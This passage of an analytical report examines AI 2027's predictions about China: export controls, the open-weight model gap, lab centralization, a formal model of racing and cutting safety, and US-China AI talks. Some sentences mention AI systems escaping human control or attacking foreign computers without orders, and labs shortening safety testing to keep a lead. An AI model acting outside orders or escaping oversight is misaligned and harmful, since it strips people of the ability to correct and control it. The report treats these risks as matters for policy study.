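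The United States moved to close this route in November 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within about a week. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

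The rule could make the centralization that AI 2027 predicts more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026. Labs that lose their foreign chips will need more of China's scarce domestic chips, and the state has much more influence over who gets those.

There is little sign of a single giant site in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centers, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing and about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They expect Huawei's campus to stay far behind until at least 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the Tianwan site 2 gigawatts by February 2027, seven times the estimated power of Huawei's campus. Only three of the 60 or so sites in Epoch AI's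 July survey are in China.

The Five-Year Plan includes a national network linking computing facilities across the country. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), sees the plan's computing policies as a response to export controls, meant to get more out of the chips China already has. Such a network could help officials find idle capacity and direct it to a favored project. But it is a poor substitute for the forecast's single site at Tianwan, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which is hard over long distances.

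### How far behind the models are

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model. By this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, which supports AI 2027's claim that the true gap at the time was wider than the one month between the releases of o1 and R1.

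Other recent measurements give slightly larger gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Both compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but Chinese labs make most of the leading open models.

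These figures probably understate China's distance from the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Despite the smaller figures, AI 2027's estimate of six months is still plausible, and China is not necessarily ahead of the forecast.

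The gap also grows with every day without a better Chinese model. If no Chinese lab improves on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's figure will reach six months in early March 2027. Slower releases at Moonshot could therefore bring the gap up to AI 2027's level, unless another Chinese lab releases a better model.

### Would centralization help?

The argument for pooling is strongest when chips are scarce. If five labs each had 300,000 H100-equivalents, none could start a training run that needed a million. By pooling their chips, they could start that run or finish a smaller one much sooner, provided the chips worked well together. A single project would also keep labs from repeating each other's failed experiments. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs spend considerable engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. A merged team could do much of that work just once.

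Security is another reason to pool chips and researchers, because guards and network engineers can protect one isolated site more easily than a dozen commercial labs. In AI 2027, the CDZ's isolation makes American cyberattacks less effective. But a single site would also be an obvious target for sabotage or a military strike, and a serious accident there could stop the whole national effort.

In AI 2027, the President's advisers argue that nationalizing OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Nobody in the story raises this objection in Beijing, though it applies there too. Competing labs try different methods, and when one succeeds, the others can see what they are doing wrong. A single management could choose a poor method and spend half the country's compute on it. The merger would also delay work while teams moved, combined their software and argued over whose approach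 to keep.

Pooling would also hurt China in ways that AI 2027 barely considers. Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese labs, whose text services earn little at home. A state collective would probably lose many of those foreign customers, and it would find it even harder to rent foreign chips. Its researchers might also have less contact with the rest of their field. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that limited mobility and compute restrictions could leave China permanently behind if major breakthroughs are no longer shared across borders. Housing the country's best researchers in a closed zone would add to that problem.

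Local officials would have reasons to resist. According to Graylin and colleagues, Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Hangzhou's leaders, for example, would do worse on all but social stability if DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best researchers moved to a power plant in another province.

China has merged scattered research before. According to the blog Plain Sight, the state combined 46 aircraft engine units into one company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China, in 2016. The blog conjectures that this engine programme could serve as the institutional home for AGI, which it compares to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and first satellite. The precedent shows that Beijing can carry out a large technical merger, but the state already controlled much of the engine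 industry, whereas private founders run the leading AI labs and depend on foreign customers and chips.

### How the forecast has scored

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measures such as benchmark scores, company revenue and compute was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. This grading stops before the China chapter begins, and they do not appear to have graded that chapter separately.

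Their figure can still imply a later deadline for the chapter. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, about 15 months before the chapter's date of mid-2026. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 15 months take 20, which moves China's decision to December 2026. At 65%, they take about 23, which moves it to March 2027. On this reading, the missing merger would be only just due, or not due for another few months.

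Political decisions probably don't follow the same timetable as technical progress, since a leader can change course overnight after a shock, or never. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles between control and growth, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy to be. A decision that depends on such beliefs could come well before or well after any date calculated from technical progress.

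*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later work from the team behind AI 2027, also weakens the excuse that events are running behind the scenario's timetable. Published on November 10, it used an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The update calculated that AI itself accounted for a speedup of 1.7 times, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, China's leaders react to this speedup, so if the real ones responded to it directly, they should have acted by now. They may not have seen it yet, because it is happening inside an American company and METR had only recently published its estimate.

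In early March 2026, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 9% chance that China would nationalize its AI research by the end of the year (*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, 2025). The market was small and used play money, so the exact number means little. Traders may also have had a formal state takeover in mind, which goes further than AI 2027's gradual version. The question closes at the end of December, so a merger in the spring of 2027 would count as a failed prediction even though it would fit the slower timetable.

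## Whether a government's commitment makes the race more dangerous

AI 2027's third claim, that rivals race harder once a government commits itself to AGI, could hold whichever government commits first.

### Where the idea of a wake-up comes from

People who expect such a moment often compare it to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within ten months the United States had created a new military research agency, now called DARPA, and passed the law that established NASA. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, later called the victories of the Go program AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". Some Americans used the phrase for their own country when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

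The years after Sputnik also show how people can misjudge a rival's strength after such a moment. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviets had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency, and politicians used it to justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

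Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to AGI in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected the Chinese and American governments to wake up within a few years to the power of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to devote enormous resources to it. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that American labs were giving China their secrets "on a silver platter". He also used the metaphor for the public, in the line "Before long, the world will wake up," which opens Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of college course slides from that November. AI 2027, published the following April, set a date for China's awakening and named a chapter after it.

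Few writers seem to use the phrase "China wakes up" outside discussions of AI 2027. On the forum LessWrong, for example, a commenter used "before China wakes up" to mark a point in the scenario's timeline. Similar phrases about the United States are also rare. In July 2026 SmarterX, a marketing blog, wrote that "Congress wakes up" in a summary of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's later scenario. In that scenario, Congress only passes a law that changes little. "AGI-pilled" is more common in discussions of the real China. Thompson uses it to describe a government and labs that devote significant money and compute to building a machine smarter than human experts.

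### How a commitment could escalate the race

Suppose an American lab expects to stay six months ahead of its Chinese competitors. It can spend three months testing a new model and still release it first. If China's government then commits to AGI and the expected lead falls to two months, the same tests would put the lab behind. The lab now has more reason to cut testing short, even though the model is no safer than before. In AI 2027, those who want to keep using Agent-4 make essentially this argument about losing the lead.

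A commitment could change the lab's behavior long before any new Chinese datacenter opened, because the lab acts on the lead it expects to have. A false report of a commitment could have the same effect.

Thompson often hears a version of this reasoning from people concerned about AI safety. They think America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't unless China does too. Since they assume China won't, they conclude that America can't. Thompson adds that people around the industry often defend American strategy this way just after admitting they are not China experts.

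The race can also escalate when one country sees the other's precautions as hostile. A rival might see an isolated datacenter as preparation for an attack, because such a datacenter is harder to retaliate against. Chip controls are a real example. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which they thought would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. They even took the American wish for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing.

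### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put the argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

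A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the extra risk only matters to the team's choice if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

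*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. At this level, no team can do better by changing its safety alone.

With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas for the model's three versions give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
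| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every column, though by less when teams have information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut back on safety.

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.6 on the model's scale gives a 40% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. A Chinese commitment that narrowed the American lead would therefore increase the danger even if the two countries became no more hostile.

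The formula also supports part of the hawks' case, because a larger lead makes the leader safer. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, argues for tighter controls on China's access to compute so that democracies can gain a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, but that does not make its argument wrong. However, the same restrictions could increase enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

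Centralization could even reduce the risk. In the version of the model without information, at maximum enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 83% with six teams and 50% with two. If the United States had a single project and China merged five labs into one, the modeled risk would fall, unless the merger also made the two sides more hostile.

These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, although American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. It gives the teams no way to negotiate and assumes they know exactly how much risk they are taking. A government that saw the advantages of AGI but not its dangers could behave more recklessly than any team in the model.

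### Would the winner dominate?

Enmity in the model partly measures how much a country expects to suffer if its rival wins. Leaders who believe the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage have reason to accept a high risk of disaster, because they think losing the race would mean permanent subordination. They would have much less reason to take that risk if they expected the loser to remain secure.

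Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. In this dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Sheehan doubts, however, that passing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over", because China could then demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept.

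Nuclear deterrence is a good reason for doubt. A country with hundreds of warheads can deter an attack as long as some would survive a first strike. A country leading in AI would have to disable nearly all of them at once, using new methods it could not test on the real target, and if it failed, the remaining warheads could destroy its own cities.

The case for a decisive advantage rests on how quickly AI might improve itself. In AI 2027, even a two-month lead becomes worth years of research, perhaps enough to find military methods that today's specialists have not imagined. A leader might also gain power without disarming anyone, through faster economic growth or better cyberattacks. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how either country might gain or lose power and influence. This approach allows for partial or temporary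 advantages, which would give the trailing country time to catch up and make an all-out gamble harder to justify.

Leaders act on what they believe, however, so doubts like Sheehan's reduce the danger only if the two governments share them.

### A forecast that could help cause the race

The belief in an AGI race became influential in Washington before there was good evidence that China was racing. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together they led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from building it first.

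In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and offers no evidence for Helberg's claim. It also refers repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

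Critics compared this to the missile gap and argued that American hawks were creating the race they claimed to be responding to, since talk of a Manhattan Project might convince Beijing that it had to start its own. Forecasts such as *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 could have a similar effect if officials in either country treat them as descriptions of what the other will do.

Some people who shared this worry still thought the critics were too confident. Errors about ChatGPT have little bearing on whether AGI is near, and Chinese policy documents from 2017 are weak evidence of what the leadership privately believes today, because China could have changed course recently and in secret. The critics' best answer was that a commission looking for evidence of a Chinese race would probably have published any it found.

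In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues against a race to superintelligence because it creates five huge problems, from mass job loss to a third world war and AIs that nobody can control. AI 2027 makes a similar point, because the CCP loses power or worse in both endings. A Chinese official who believed the story would have a strong reason to avoid the race, although they might instead decide that China had to start sooner.

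According to Axios, US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, so the scenario reached someone who could act on it. Its effect on policy is much harder to judge. There is still no public sign of a Chinese crash program, which suggests that the forecast has not led Beijing to start one so far. In Washington, belief in a race was already strong before AI 2027 came out.

### Whether taking AGI seriously leads to caution

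A government that grasps the importance of AGI could become afraid of what it would do at home. The wake-up metaphor leaves out this possibility because it assumes that such a government will want to build AGI first. China's leaders highly value stability, and AI could help citizens organize against them, although it can also help the leaders watch and censor the public. In the United States, many Republicans fear that technology companies will use AI to censor them, and many Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. Even during the Cold War, domestic conflicts often mattered more to Americans than the contest with the Soviet Union, and the government never organized the whole country around that contest.

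Some Chinese evidence fits this view. In July 2024 a Party document called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan considered this the clearest sign yet that such concerns had reached the top leadership and that it intended to act. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 and security minister Chen Yixin's essay on AI's risks show that official concern has continued. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, has warned that a country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI could help small groups misuse biology.

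A government can be careful about how its people use AI and still want the most capable models for itself. Beijing can censor chatbots without slowing research, and in September 2026 it rejected American calls to slow down. Fear of losing control of AI would restrain the race only if it outweighed the fear of falling behind.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In mid-2026, the paper still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

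Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI. When reporters asked Trump what guardrails he had discussed, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The Wire China relayed reports of three planned topics: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

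Bessent said in May that follow-up meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but by late July the two sides were planning them for September and had not settled who would attend. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, while China wanted technical rather than political talks. Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, China rejected an American accusation that Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

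At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The channel is the most practical step so far toward preparing for a loss of control, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

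Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and talked about superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation. This covers more than the nuclear decisions in the Lima statement, but "major" is open to interpretation, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

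These talks have gone further than the failed Chinese overtures in AI 2027, and they began before any crisis like the scenario's theft of Agent-2. But they have not limited the race itself. No announced agreement restricts how much compute either country can use, how capable its models can become, or how far AI can automate AI research. The United States also tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

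### AI 2040 and the verified slowdown

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, proposes a deal that would limit the race directly. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A government's commitment speeds up the race in AI 2027, but the two governments in AI 2040 take AI just as seriously and slow it down.

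Under this "Plan A", each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the world temporarily pauses new training runs. Inspectors could check that datacenters are running only existing models. Companies in several countries then build more capable AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. He and his coauthors prefer this plan to a permanent pause, which they think would eventually collapse and restart the race, perhaps in worse conditions. The longer such a pause lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed.

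Verification addresses the prisoner's dilemma by letting a country slow down without trusting its rival, but it does not settle how much power each country would have afterwards. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

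Other critics think the plan relies too much on diplomacy between rivals and too little on domestic politics. They argue that an international agreement would last longer if each country already had its own laws to build on, and that treating a race as the default could make one more likely. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. If that doubt is right, the belief that made a treaty possible could also lead Washington to take over its own labs, as AI 2027 forecast Beijing would.

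Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that the politics are unfavorable, citing a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even though the audience would probably not listen.
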